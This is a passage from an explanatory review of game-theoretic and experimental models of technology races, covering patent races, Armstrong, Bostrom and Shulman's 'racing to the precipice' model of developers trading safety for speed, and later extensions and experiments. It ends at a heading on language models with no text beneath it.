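where u is its current effort and z is the knowledge it has built up. The constants λ and γ set how much each contributes, and ψ sets whether extra knowledge matters more or less as it accumulates. Knowledge may also decay, for example when staff leave.

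A firm with a large stock of knowledge has a good chance of success even if it spends little today, so it tends to reduce its effort. The follower eventually works harder than the leader, though it may work less in the early stages if each extra unit of knowledge adds more than the last. Competition is not always fiercest when the firms are level.

The difference comes largely from what the follower can achieve with its next breakthrough. In Grossman and Shapiro's race, that breakthrough only brings it level with the leader, whereas in Doraszelski's the follower could make the winning discovery at any time. It also gains more from winning than the leader does, because its current prospects are worse. A firm that makes no effort in Doraszelski's model pays nothing, so a discouraged follower can slow down without having to decide whether to leave the race.

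Doraszelski cites four empirical studies in which lagging firms tried to catch up, at least in some cases, and gives the sequencing of the human genome as an example. After Celera Genomics, a private company, entered in 1998, the publicly funded Human Genome Project sped up and moved its target date from 2005 to 2003. Celera had started well behind but completed a draft in 2000, and Doraszelski counts it as the winner. The example fits a model in which rivals respond to each other more closely than it fits one in which they stop competing once someone gets ahead.

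### Laboratory races

Experiments let researchers set the prize, costs and starting positions, then compare people's behavior with the equilibrium. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested Harris and Vickers's multi-stage model by having people invest over several periods to win a prize, with chance affecting how fast they progressed. Competitors who were level invested more near the end, as the model predicts. But investment rose with progress in general, which the model does not explain, so this result may not be evidence for the model.

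The predictions about gaps were less accurate. Leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, and the races did not become less intense as the gap widened. Zizzo found only limited support for the theory.

*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) removed luck from progress, which sharpened the predictions. In eight sessions, 94 participants played 470 two-person races. The first player to reach 16 points won 20 units of experimental money, worth five Canadian dollars, and players who reached 16 in the same round shared the prize. In each round a player could add no points, one point for 0.2 units or two points for 0.8. If both invested, each received an extra point, representing knowledge spillovers between firms. Everyone played ten races against changing opponents, five long ones in which the follower started at zero and five short ones in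 which the follower started at eight. The players began level or with a gap of two or four points.

The experiment uses a version of the 1983 race in which firms see each other's moves with a delay. Players one point apart should therefore again choose at random, and a follower two or more points behind should give up, leaving the leader to invest one point a round until it finishes. Level players should both invest two points a round. These choices depend only on the gap between the players, not on their distance from the target.

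As predicted, players invested most when level, less when ahead and least when behind. In the long races, they averaged 1.65 points a round when level, 1.47 when ahead and 0.84 when behind. In the short races, the averages were 1.76, 1.54 and 0.96. Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time.

But followers gave up much later than they should have. These are the choices players made at gaps of two to four points, where every follower should have invested nothing and every leader should have invested one point.

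| Position | Nothing | One point | Two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 behind | 53% | 16% | 31% |
| 3 behind | 33% | 21% | 47% |
| 2 behind | 21% | 18% | 61% |
| 2 ahead | 3% | 24% | 73% |
| 3 ahead | 3% | 53% | 44% |
| 4 ahead | 4% | 45% | 51% |

Across all positions and players, 62.4% of choices were consistent with the theory. When the gap was five or more, followers acted as the theory predicts 94% of the time on average. Followers gave up only once the gap was large, and most leaders who were two points ahead kept sprinting to protect a position that should already have been safe.

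This persistence led to unnecessary competition, which reduced the players' earnings. When one player started two points ahead in a long race, the pair lost 20% of the most they could have earned together, although the predicted loss was zero. Pairs who started level lost 27%, less than the predicted 38%, partly because one player often pulled ahead and the race then became less intense.

The effect of distance is less clear. Players invested more on average in the short races (1.34 points a round) than in the long ones (1.19). But the difference appeared only in sessions that began with the short races, and the averages were almost equal when the long races came first. Some of the apparent effect of distance may therefore come from experience, since players' choices moved closer to the equilibrium in the second half of a session.

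Kassab and Xie also found that players invested more after a round in which both received the extra point, and they interpret the point as an incentive. But players received it only when both had invested, so the higher investment may also simply reflect that these pairs were still competing.

Players' mistakes explain part of the gap between theory and behaviour. Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, ran an experiment on races with several prizes and no fixed end. Players responded far less than theory predicted to small changes in the set-up, which should have switched them between sustained competition and a settled lead. Most races tended towards a settled lead. A model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes err fitted their behaviour better than exact equilibrium did. A follower who expects the leader to make mistakes also has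 some reason to stay in the race.

Another experiment let players choose whether to cooperate on research. As Kassab and Xie report, Silipo found in 2005 that players who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started apart, but stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. This fits the prediction that the last stage is the most competitive.

Brüggemann and Bizer point out in *Laboratory experiments in innovation research* that small prizes and student volunteers limit how far the results of experiments of this kind apply to companies and governments. The players here also risked only their own earnings, whereas newer experiments on AI races let participants choose between safe and unsafe development.

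In Kassab and Xie's long races, followers invested 1.10 points a round when they played those races first, but only 0.59 when they had already played five short ones. The inexperienced followers kept trying to catch up long after the theory predicts they would stop. A race to AGI would happen once, without practice rounds, so their behavior may be the better guide to how followers would act in one.

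## The race to the precipice: giving up safety to arrive first

In the patent-race models, a firm goes faster by spending more money. An AI developer can also go faster by skipping tests and precautions, and if that leads to a disaster, its rivals may suffer as much as it does. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short model of this choice, and much later work starts from it. The paper first appeared as a report of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and *AI & Society* published it in 2016.

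### One score for the whole race

In the precipice model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is

c − s

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner's safety is s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.

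A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Teams don't care who wins when e is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. A team that drops all its precautions adds one point to its score. If µ is 10, that is rarely enough to overtake a stronger team, but if µ is 0.5, it is enough to overtake any team that stays fully safe.

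The teams in this model choose their levels of safety once, at the same time, and a single comparison of their scores decides the race. Progress doesn't accumulate, so a team can't speed up when a rival draws level or take more care when it pulls ahead. Armstrong and colleagues describe each team trimming its precautions a little in response to the others, but they calculate only the equilibrium at which the trimming would stop. They do this for three cases, which differ in what the teams know about capability.

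### When nobody knows how capable anyone is

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. Since all teams are in the same position, they all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

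Suppose that one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. This changes the result only if the team would otherwise have lost by less than ε. Whatever the capability of its best rival, the chance that the team's own capability lies within ε below it is ε/µ, so its chance of winning rises by that amount. Winning is worth s on average, and losing to a rival with the same safety is worth (1 − e)s. The difference is se, so the expected gain from the cut is

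(ε/µ) × se

The cost arises when the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. In those cases the chance of disaster is now ε higher, so the expected cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives

s = µ/(en)

If µ/(en) is at least 1, where e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise they choose a safety level of µ/(en), and the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). When e is 1 and µ is 2, two teams choose complete safety, but five teams choose a safety level of 0.4 and face a 60% risk of disaster.

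A cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same ε/µ however many rivals it has. The number of rivals affects only the expected harm from the cut, which is lower when there are many, because the team will probably lose and its own carelessness does harm only if it wins.

### When each team knows its own capability

A team that knows its own capability, x, but nothing about its rivals wins if all of them are weaker, which has probability (x/µ)^(n − 1). A weak team therefore has little to lose by cutting corners on safety, since it would seldom have won anyway, while a strong team has good reason to be careful.

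Because stronger teams spend part of their advantage on safety, the teams' scores are closer together than their capabilities, and a small cut can overtake more rivals. If s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability, a cut of ε lets a team beat rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − s′) above its own. Setting the gain equal to the cost and cancelling common factors gives

se(n − 1) = x(1 − s′)

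The solution is a straight line:

s = x/(en − e + 1)

again with a maximum of 1. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team's safety is half its capability. The winner is the most capable team, whose capability averages µn/(n + 1). As long as no team reaches complete safety, the risk is therefore

1 − µn / ((n + 1)(en − e + 1))

When µ is larger than en − e + 1, the strongest teams are completely safe, and the risk is (en − e + 1)^n / ((n + 1)µ^n).

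### When everyone's capability is public

If all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the two strongest teams matters. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its AI would then be worth about s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It prefers to lose when

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses Δ/e, the highest safety level at which the second team won't try to overtake, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. With capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. The follower takes no precautions, which brings its score level with the leader's, so the leader would lose if it were any more careful.

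The average gap between the top two teams is µ/(n + 1). When µ is below e, the risk is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)). When µ is larger, some gaps exceed e, and the risk is

1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)^(n + 1) / (e(n + 1)µ^n)

The table gives the risk of disaster in all three cases when µ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
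| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The most capable team wins in every equilibrium in the table. It would also win if every team chose complete safety, so the risks the teams take don't change who wins. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and public capabilities, each team's expected payoff is 0.29, compared with 0.5 if both could commit to complete safety.

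### What raises and lowers the risk

A larger µ reduces the risk in all three cases because cutting corners gives a team a smaller relative advantage. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and public capabilities, the risk is 83% when µ is 0.5 and 10% when µ is 10. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can do much about µ, since it depends mainly on the technology, but they suggest favouring research where taking risks brings little reward.

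Lower enmity also reduces the risk wherever there is any. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a pledge to the model, under which the winner gives a share τ of its profits to good causes. If w measures how bad firms consider those donations, on the same scale as enmity, the pledge reduces enmity from e to

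e(1 − τ)/(1 − τw)

Suppose the winner gives away half its profits and w is 0.4. An enmity of 1 then falls to 0.625, and the risk for two teams with public capabilities falls from 42% to 28%. But Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to break its promise to share.

Knowledge of capabilities can increase the risk, which is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Whether private or public knowledge is more dangerous depends on µ and enmity. When each of n teams knows only its own capability, the winner is reckless only if every team is weak, and for large µ the chance of that falls in proportion to 1/µ^n. When capabilities are public, the winner is reckless whenever the second team is close behind, and the chance of that falls only in proportion to 1/µ. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 10, the risk is 1.3% with private knowledge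 and 10% with public knowledge. The order reverses when µ and enmity are both low. If both are 0.5, the risk is 78% with private knowledge and 67% with public knowledge.

Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Each team is less careful at any given capability, but the most capable of five teams is much less likely to be weak than the most capable of two. If capabilities were public, the same change would raise the risk from 10% to 22%. Armstrong and colleagues see little use in splitting teams up, because the benefit would depend on keeping the new teams ignorant of each other's capabilities.

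### Adding luck to the race

The highest score always wins in the precipice model, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this with a rule that leaves room for luck. Two states compete, and if their scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

where exp is the exponential function. They call m the decisiveness of the race. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time when m is 1, 73% when m is 5 and 88% when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the precipice model.

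Luck matters most to states that know they are level. In the precipice model their gap is zero, so neither takes any precautions. Under the new rule, a level state that cuts its safety by ε raises its chance of winning by only mε/4. The gain from the cut is (mε/4) × se and the cost is ε/2, which gives

s = 2/(em)

At an enmity of 0.9, evenly matched states choose a safety level of 0.22 when m is 10 and 0.44 when m is 5. They choose complete safety when m is below about 2.2.

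More decisive races are more dangerous under most of the conditions that Emery-Xu and colleagues examine. Decisiveness also determines whether making capabilities public reduces the danger. In their simulations with an enmity of 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public capabilities are riskier than private ones when decisiveness (m) is above about 6, and safer when it is below. Public knowledge is dangerous mainly because it reveals when a race is close. Luck makes cutting corners much less worthwhile in a close race, but it does less to restrain a weak state that can't see where its rival stands.

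This narrows the 2013 warning about information. Publishing capabilities is most dangerous when the remaining steps are clear and a small lead decides the race. It may reduce risk while research is still uncertain. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of an endless race, rivals can sustain mutual restraint more easily when they can observe each other.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States then spent heavily and tested a bomb despite fears that it might ignite the atmosphere. They illustrate private information with the missile race of the 1950s, when the United States believed Soviet boasts and built 40 intercontinental missiles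 by 1961, while the Soviet Union had four.

They chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases can't count as tests of it. The missile example is especially weak evidence about safety because it shows how many weapons each side built, not what precautions each side took. It resembles the arms race in Richardson's model more than a race to a finish line.

### Whose precautions count

A laboratory that is losing could still cause a disaster, for instance while testing an advanced system. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by giving the winner's precautions a weight of γ and the loser's a weight of 1 − γ. When neither state knows any capabilities, this multiplies the safety they choose by

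γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e)

unless they were already at the maximum with room to spare. If the two weights are equal and enmity is 0.9, the states choose only 55% as much safety as when the winner's precautions alone count. Each state now bears the whole cost of its precautions in lost speed, while part of the benefit goes to its rival.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) assumes that the most reckless developer sets the risk for everyone. Each developer chooses how loosely to restrict its technology, and a disaster follows if the loosest choice exceeds an unknown threshold. Otherwise, the developers compete under Tullock's contest rule, and looser restrictions give a developer an advantage.

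A developer that is stricter than the loosest one can relax its restrictions to match, which improves its chances of winning without adding to the risk of disaster. All developers therefore end up equally loose, even if some fear a disaster much more than others. How loose they become depends only on the developer that values victory most.

Adding rivals makes this race safer. In Polborn's numerical example, the loss from a disaster is ten times the value of winning, and the risk rises in proportion to looseness. With a contest exponent of 3, the chance of disaster is 6.7% for two developers and 4.5% for five. With an exponent of 30, it is 42% for two and 32% for five. A single developer would take no risk, because it would gain nothing by doing so.

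The two models give different results for extra rivals because they make different assumptions about when recklessness does harm. In the precipice model, a team's recklessness does harm only if the team wins, so the expected harm falls as rivals enter. In Polborn's model, it can destroy everyone even if the team loses, so most of the expected harm remains. A small advantage is also less likely to beat four rivals than one. Whether a new AI laboratory adds to the danger therefore depends partly on whether a losing laboratory could cause a catastrophe.

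Polborn's result holds as long as the benefit of winning is no greater than the harm from a disaster. It also assumes that developers settle on the safest equilibrium available. Every developer being completely reckless is also always an equilibrium, because one developer's restraint can't reduce the risk when another shows none.

### Waiting until the technology is safer

Real developers can also postpone deployment. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states whose technical knowledge grows over time, partly by chance, so a state that is behind can catch up. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better.

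When capabilities are public in the precipice model, a race is most dangerous when the competitors are equally capable. Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern if enmity is moderate or the laggard is far behind, because the laggard then avoids risk unless it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on a risky version of the technology while it still has a chance of winning, which may push the leader into taking more risk too. In that case, the danger falls if the laggard catches up. A large lead is therefore reassuring only if the state behind has little hope of winning or could accept losing.

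### Does safety always cost speed?

In the score c − s, each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. Some precautions clearly take time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

Safety training can also make a model less capable, which researchers call the alignment tax or safety tax. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the tax on reasoning as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model on two sets of safety examples. The set that made the model safer also reduced its general abilities more. According to the survey, newer methods reduce the loss but don't fully eliminate it, leaving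 a slight drop.

The size of the safety tax depends on the method. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which training on shorter reasoning examples gave a better trade-off between safety and reasoning. Another survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), concludes that the evidence doesn't justify treating a loss of usefulness as unavoidable. These findings support a trade-off in many cases, but not one of a fixed size. They concern ways of training existing models to behave safely, so they may be a poor guide to how much developers would have to give up to make a far more powerful AI safe.

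A small change to the precipice model shows which improvements in safety methods would help. Suppose each unit of safety costs k units of speed, so that the score is c − ks. When nobody knows any capabilities, the teams then choose

s = µ/(ken)

If safety slows teams half as much, they choose twice as much of it. For the five teams in the table with an enmity of 1, safety rises from 0.4 to 0.8, and the risk of disaster falls from 60% to 20%.

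Suppose instead that the first 0.3 units of safety no longer slow a team down, while each additional unit slows it as much as before. The five teams still choose 0.4, because cutting safety below that level gains them as much speed as before. They all move faster, and the risk stays at 60%. The change lowers the risk only if it covers more than the 0.4 units they would have chosen anyway.

Stafford and colleagues find that safer technology can increase the total risk, because states respond by deploying versions they would otherwise consider too dangerous. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce the risk. That level is lower when enmity is high, because bitter rivals are willing to deploy dangerous versions even without the improvement.

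### How many firms, and how rich

The precipice model gives no value to a world in which nobody builds the AI, so it can't show whether the teams would prefer not to race at all. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) addresses this with a model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of what the paper calls doom but delays AGI.

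If more firms share the same total industry resources, they devote a larger fraction to speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in doom. This agrees with most cases of the precipice model but conflicts with Polborn's earlier result that extra rivals reduce the risk.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Below that size, a firm expects to benefit from achieving AGI. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

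Suppose that AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the other, that doom costs each firm 200, and that the chance of doom is 40%. Even a firm that is certain to arrive first expects 60 − 80 = −20. With an even chance of winning against one rival, it expects 30 − 80 = −50. But if it leaves and the rival builds AGI with the same risk, it expects −80. It therefore stays in, although both firms would be better off if neither built AGI. In the patent races, a firm could escape an expected loss by quitting, but here a firm that quits gives up its chance at the prize and still faces the risk of doom.

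When every firm has more resources, AGI tends to arrive sooner whatever the number of firms, but the effect on the risk of doom changes sign at the critical size. With few firms, extra resources can reduce the risk, because each firm can put more into both safety and speed. Restricting computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes gain by committing to a slower, safer approach, because its competitors respond by slowing down too.

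Competition can also make firms hold back for too long. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can cause premature deployment, especially when the firms' technologies are similar. But firms may also wait to learn from their rivals' experience, and then fewer may enter than would maximise their joint profits. The precipice model excludes this kind of waiting because a team that lets its rivals go first loses the race.

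## Safety chosen step by step: an evolutionary model and its tests on people and language models

Teams in the precipice model choose their level of safety once, but a real developer chooses again with each new system and may have seen what its rivals did last time. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which teams choose between safe and unsafe work at every step towards the prize. The model appeared in a journal in 2020 under the same title, and in 2026 researchers tested versions of it on people and on language models.

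### Steps, setbacks and imitation

Two teams each need to complete W steps to reach a prize of B. A safe team completes one step a round and pays c for its precautions. An unsafe team pays nothing for precautions and completes s steps a round, where s is more than 1, so it needs W/s rounds. The first to finish takes the whole prize, and teams that finish together share it. In each round the teams also divide sales worth b in proportion to their speeds.

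Unsafe work can lead to a setback that wipes out everything the team has earned. A team that is always unsafe has a setback with probability p, and a team that is unsafe half the time has half that risk. The setback affects only the team that has it, so a safe rival loses nothing. Inspectors may also discover unsafe work in any round, in which case the team loses that round's sales but keeps its place in the race.

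Each team follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe. A conditionally safe team starts safely and then copies its rival's previous move.

Han and colleagues don't assume that teams work out the best strategy. They use evolutionary game theory, in which strategies spread by imitation. A population of teams (100 in their calculations) race each other in pairs, and now and then one team compares its average payoff, f₁, with another team's, f₂. It adopts the other team's strategy with probability

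1 / (1 + e^(−β(f₂ − f₁)))

When β is zero, the team ignores payoffs and copies half the time. When β is large, it almost always copies a more successful team and almost never a less successful one. Occasionally a team also tries a strategy at random. In a large population with two strategies, the one that earns more against an even mix of both is more likely to take over.

### When the finish is near

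If W is small, the prize is worth far more than the sales along the way, and we can ignore the sales. Han and colleagues measure payoffs per round. Two safe teams share the prize over W rounds, which gives each of them B/2W a round. Two unsafe teams share it over W/s rounds and keep it with probability 1 − p, so each gets (1 − p)sB/2W. All teams are therefore better off safe when

p > 1 − 1/s

An unsafe team that races a safe one wins the whole prize, worth (1 − p)sB/W a round, and the safe team gets nothing. Against an even mix of rivals, safe teams earn more than unsafe ones only when

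p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe steps are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk of a setback is between them, unsafe play spreads even though every team would do better if all played safe. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone. Below 33%, the teams would choose unsafe play even if they could decide together. Above 78%, safe play spreads on its own.

The table shows payoffs per round for a prize of 10,000 that is 100 steps away. A safe team that meets an unsafe one always gets zero.

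| Risk of setback | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Play that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | Unsafe |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 | Unsafe |
| 70% | 50 | 22.5 | 45 | Unsafe |
| 80% | 50 | 15 | 30 | Safe |

At a risk of 60%, a team does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does. At 70%, it does better by being safe if its rival is safe, but unsafe play still spreads because a safe team loses everything against an unsafe one.

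Conditional safety doesn't help in a short race. By the time a conditionally safe team sees its rival's first unsafe move, it is half a step behind, and copying the rival from then on only keeps the gap constant. Inspections don't help much either, because they make an unsafe team lose some sales but not the prize. More rivals make matters worse, since one unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones. With five teams, the upper threshold rises from 78% to 94%, while the lower one stays at 33%.

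The lower threshold depends on measuring payoffs per round. This makes a prize's value proportional to how quickly a team wins it, as if the winner could immediately start another race of the same kind. A race to AGI would probably happen only once. If teams cared about their total payoff instead, two unsafe teams would gain nothing from finishing together sooner, and all teams would be better off playing safe at any risk above zero. Unsafe play would then spread at any risk up to 67%, regardless of how much faster it was.

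### When the finish is far away

In a long race, sales matter more than the prize. Suppose sales are worth 4 a round and safety costs 1. Before any setback, two safe teams earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe teams earn 2 each. When an unsafe team faces a safe one, the unsafe team earns 2.4 and the safe team earns 0.6. Conditional safety becomes more effective in a long race because a team that loses a little in the first round has thousands more rounds to match its rival's choices.

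The next table applies the full payoff formulas to a prize of 10,000, with unsafe steps 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and no inspections. Each heading is true when the risk of a setback is above the figure given.

| Steps to the prize | All would gain from safety | Conditional safety spreads | Conditional safety spreads, if copying an unsafe rival is also risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 77% | 78% |
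| 2,500 | 40% | 62% | 73% |
| 10,000 | 45% | 44% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 25% | 50% |

The first two columns of percentages follow Han and colleagues. The range of risks in which unsafe play spreads against everyone's interest shrinks as the race gets longer, and it disappears at about 10,000 steps. In still longer races the dilemma is reversed. At a million steps and a risk between 25% and 50%, safe play spreads even though the teams would earn more from unsafe play. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking when the finish is far away.

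That conclusion depends heavily on how the model treats setbacks. Their formulas assign no setback risk to a conditionally safe team that copies an unsafe rival, although that team is unsafe in every round after the first. If both teams face the same risk, as in the last column, the dilemma shrinks more slowly and never reverses. Han and colleagues themselves find that the reversal disappears if a setback hits the rival as hard as the team that caused it. They also count only the developers' earnings as social welfare, so counting harm to anyone else would strengthen the case for safety.

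Inspections work much better in a long race. If inspectors caught half of all unsafe rounds, always-safe teams would outcompete always-unsafe teams whatever the risk of a setback. A regulator who can only take away sales therefore has more influence over developers who expect a long race than over those who think they are about to win.

The only distance that matters in this model is the total length of the race. The model includes no strategy of speeding up when a team falls behind or nears the finish, so it can't produce the changes of pace seen in the staged patent races. Imitation also requires many races and many teams, which a race to AGI wouldn't provide.

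### The same choice in an experiment

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (July 2026) reported how people play a game based on this model. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The round payoffs were those of the long race above, so an unsafe move always earned 1.4 units more than a safe one. After each round, the players saw both players' moves, earnings and progress.

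Each race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only players who won or tied then faced a private risk of losing everything they had earned in the race. This risk was the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

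The contest ends at a deadline, and each player's risk falls only on that player. Players therefore can't delay the end by both holding back, and a reckless player can harm the rival only by beating it. So the experiment can show how people respond to a competitor, but not whether they would endanger others to reach a finish line first.

If both players are always safe, each expects 59 units. If both are always unsafe, each expects 61 when the maximum risk is 10%, 27 when it is 60%, and 7 when it is 90%. But a player who is always safe can lose to a rival who is unsafe just once. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, one unsafe move against a safe rival wins by half a step and carries a 10% risk, so it raises the unsafe player's expected payoff from 59 to 99.

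The best reply to a player who is always unsafe depends on the maximum risk. When that maximum is 90%, a conditionally safe player finishes half a step behind and earns 16.6 units in nine rounds without any risk. A player who was also unsafe throughout would tie and earn only 6.8. Losing is better here because the setback doesn't affect the loser, but it would if a reckless winner caused a disaster for everyone.

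### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's attitudes to risk, measured with a choice of gambles before the race, to predict their moves. The data supported neither prediction. They added the 10% group after play in the first two groups had differed from their model's predictions.

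The main regressions cover 338 participants and 2,888 decisions, starting from the second round. On average, participants made unsafe moves 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10% and 56% of the time in each of the other two groups. The difference between the 10% group and the others was barely significant in direct comparisons and not significant in the regressions.

These averages are far from what the evolutionary model predicts when imitation is strong, which is that almost everyone plays unsafe at 10% and 60% and almost nobody does at 90%. To fit the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make imitation 200 times weaker and random changes of strategy more common. The fitted model reproduces the general pattern, but mostly by assuming that people's choices are noisy.

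The clearest other pattern in the data was that people were more likely to choose an unsafe move after their rival had chosen one. In the fullest regression, the coefficient on the rival's last move is 0.607 (p = 0.002). This is a change in log-odds, so a player who would otherwise have an even chance of choosing an unsafe move would choose it about 65% of the time after an unsafe move by the rival. The estimate applies to players who were safe in the previous round and roughly level with their rival.

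The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect of a player's position depends on what both players did in the previous round. Summing the coefficients from the fullest regression gives these changes in the log-odds of an unsafe move for each step a player is ahead.

| Previous round | Change per step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both safe | −0.30 |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | −0.08 |
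| Player unsafe, rival safe | +0.17 |
| Both unsafe | +0.21 |

After a round in which both players were safe, a player who is one step behind would choose an unsafe move about 57% of the time instead of 50%. The effect (p = 0.048) is no longer significant if the regression leaves out the player's first move. After a player has been unsafe, being behind goes with less unsafe play. In simpler regressions that estimate one effect of position for all situations, being ahead goes with slightly more unsafe play, but the effect isn't significant at the 5% level.

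Unsafe moves also create leads, so people who like to take risks are often ahead, which could hide a real tendency to take risks when behind. The link to the rival's last move could also be partly misleading, because some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout. When Fernández Domingos and Han allowed each pair its own baseline, the coefficient on the rival's move fell to 0.282, just short of significance. They describe all these results as exploratory associations, and the regressions explain little of the variation in people's choices.

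### Why followers gamble, and when leaders do

Contest theory gives a reason to expect players who are behind to take more risks. Liu (2023), in *Hail Mary Pass*, models two players competing for a prize P. The player in front wins it at a hazard rate λ, so the contest ends at a random time, as in the experiment. A safe approach makes progress at a steady speed of 1. A risky approach has an average speed of 1 + π, with random gains and losses whose size depends on σ. Each player pays a running cost c and can quit for good. The only risk in the model is losing ground, and it does not include the possibility of a disaster.

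In equilibrium, a follower who stays in the contest always takes the risky approach, even if that approach is slower on average. If both players took the safe approach, the gap would never change, and the follower would keep spending to stay in a contest it couldn't win. The risky approach brings random gains and losses, which give the follower some chance of getting ahead before the contest ends, and it can quit if it falls further behind.

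For example, suppose the prize is 100, the running cost is 5 a year, the leader's hazard rate is 0.2 and the discount rate is 5%. The risky approach is no faster on average, but σ is 1, so a typical gain or loss over a year is as large as a year's safe progress. The follower keeps gambling until it is about two years' progress behind, then quits. If σ is 0.1, it quits when it is about 0.2 years' progress behind. As σ approaches zero, any lead makes the follower give up, as in the 1983 patent race model.

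The leader has something to lose, so it gambles only if the risky approach is faster on average. Liu proves that it takes this approach at any lead when

π/σ ≥ ½ √(r + λ) f(λP/c)

where r is the discount rate and f is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as the contest becomes more profitable. In the example, the risky approach would have to be at least 22% faster. If it were 10% faster, the leader would stay safe while its lead was small and start gambling once the follower was within about 0.85 years' progress of quitting. A lucky gain would then drive the follower out, while a loss would probably still leave the leader in front.

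Unsafe moves in the experiment work differently, because they bring certain progress and a possible penalty at the end. Even a player who is sure to lose has a reason to choose them, since each one earns an extra 1.4 units and the penalty never applies to the loser. When a follower is unsafe, the experiment can't distinguish this motive from fear of defeat. For a safe leader who is certain to win a nine-round race, one unsafe move adds about 7 units of expected losses when the maximum risk is 60%, but only about 1.2 when it is 10%. That is less than the 1.4 units the move earns, so even a secure leader in the 10% group had a small incentive to be unsafe.

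### How language models played

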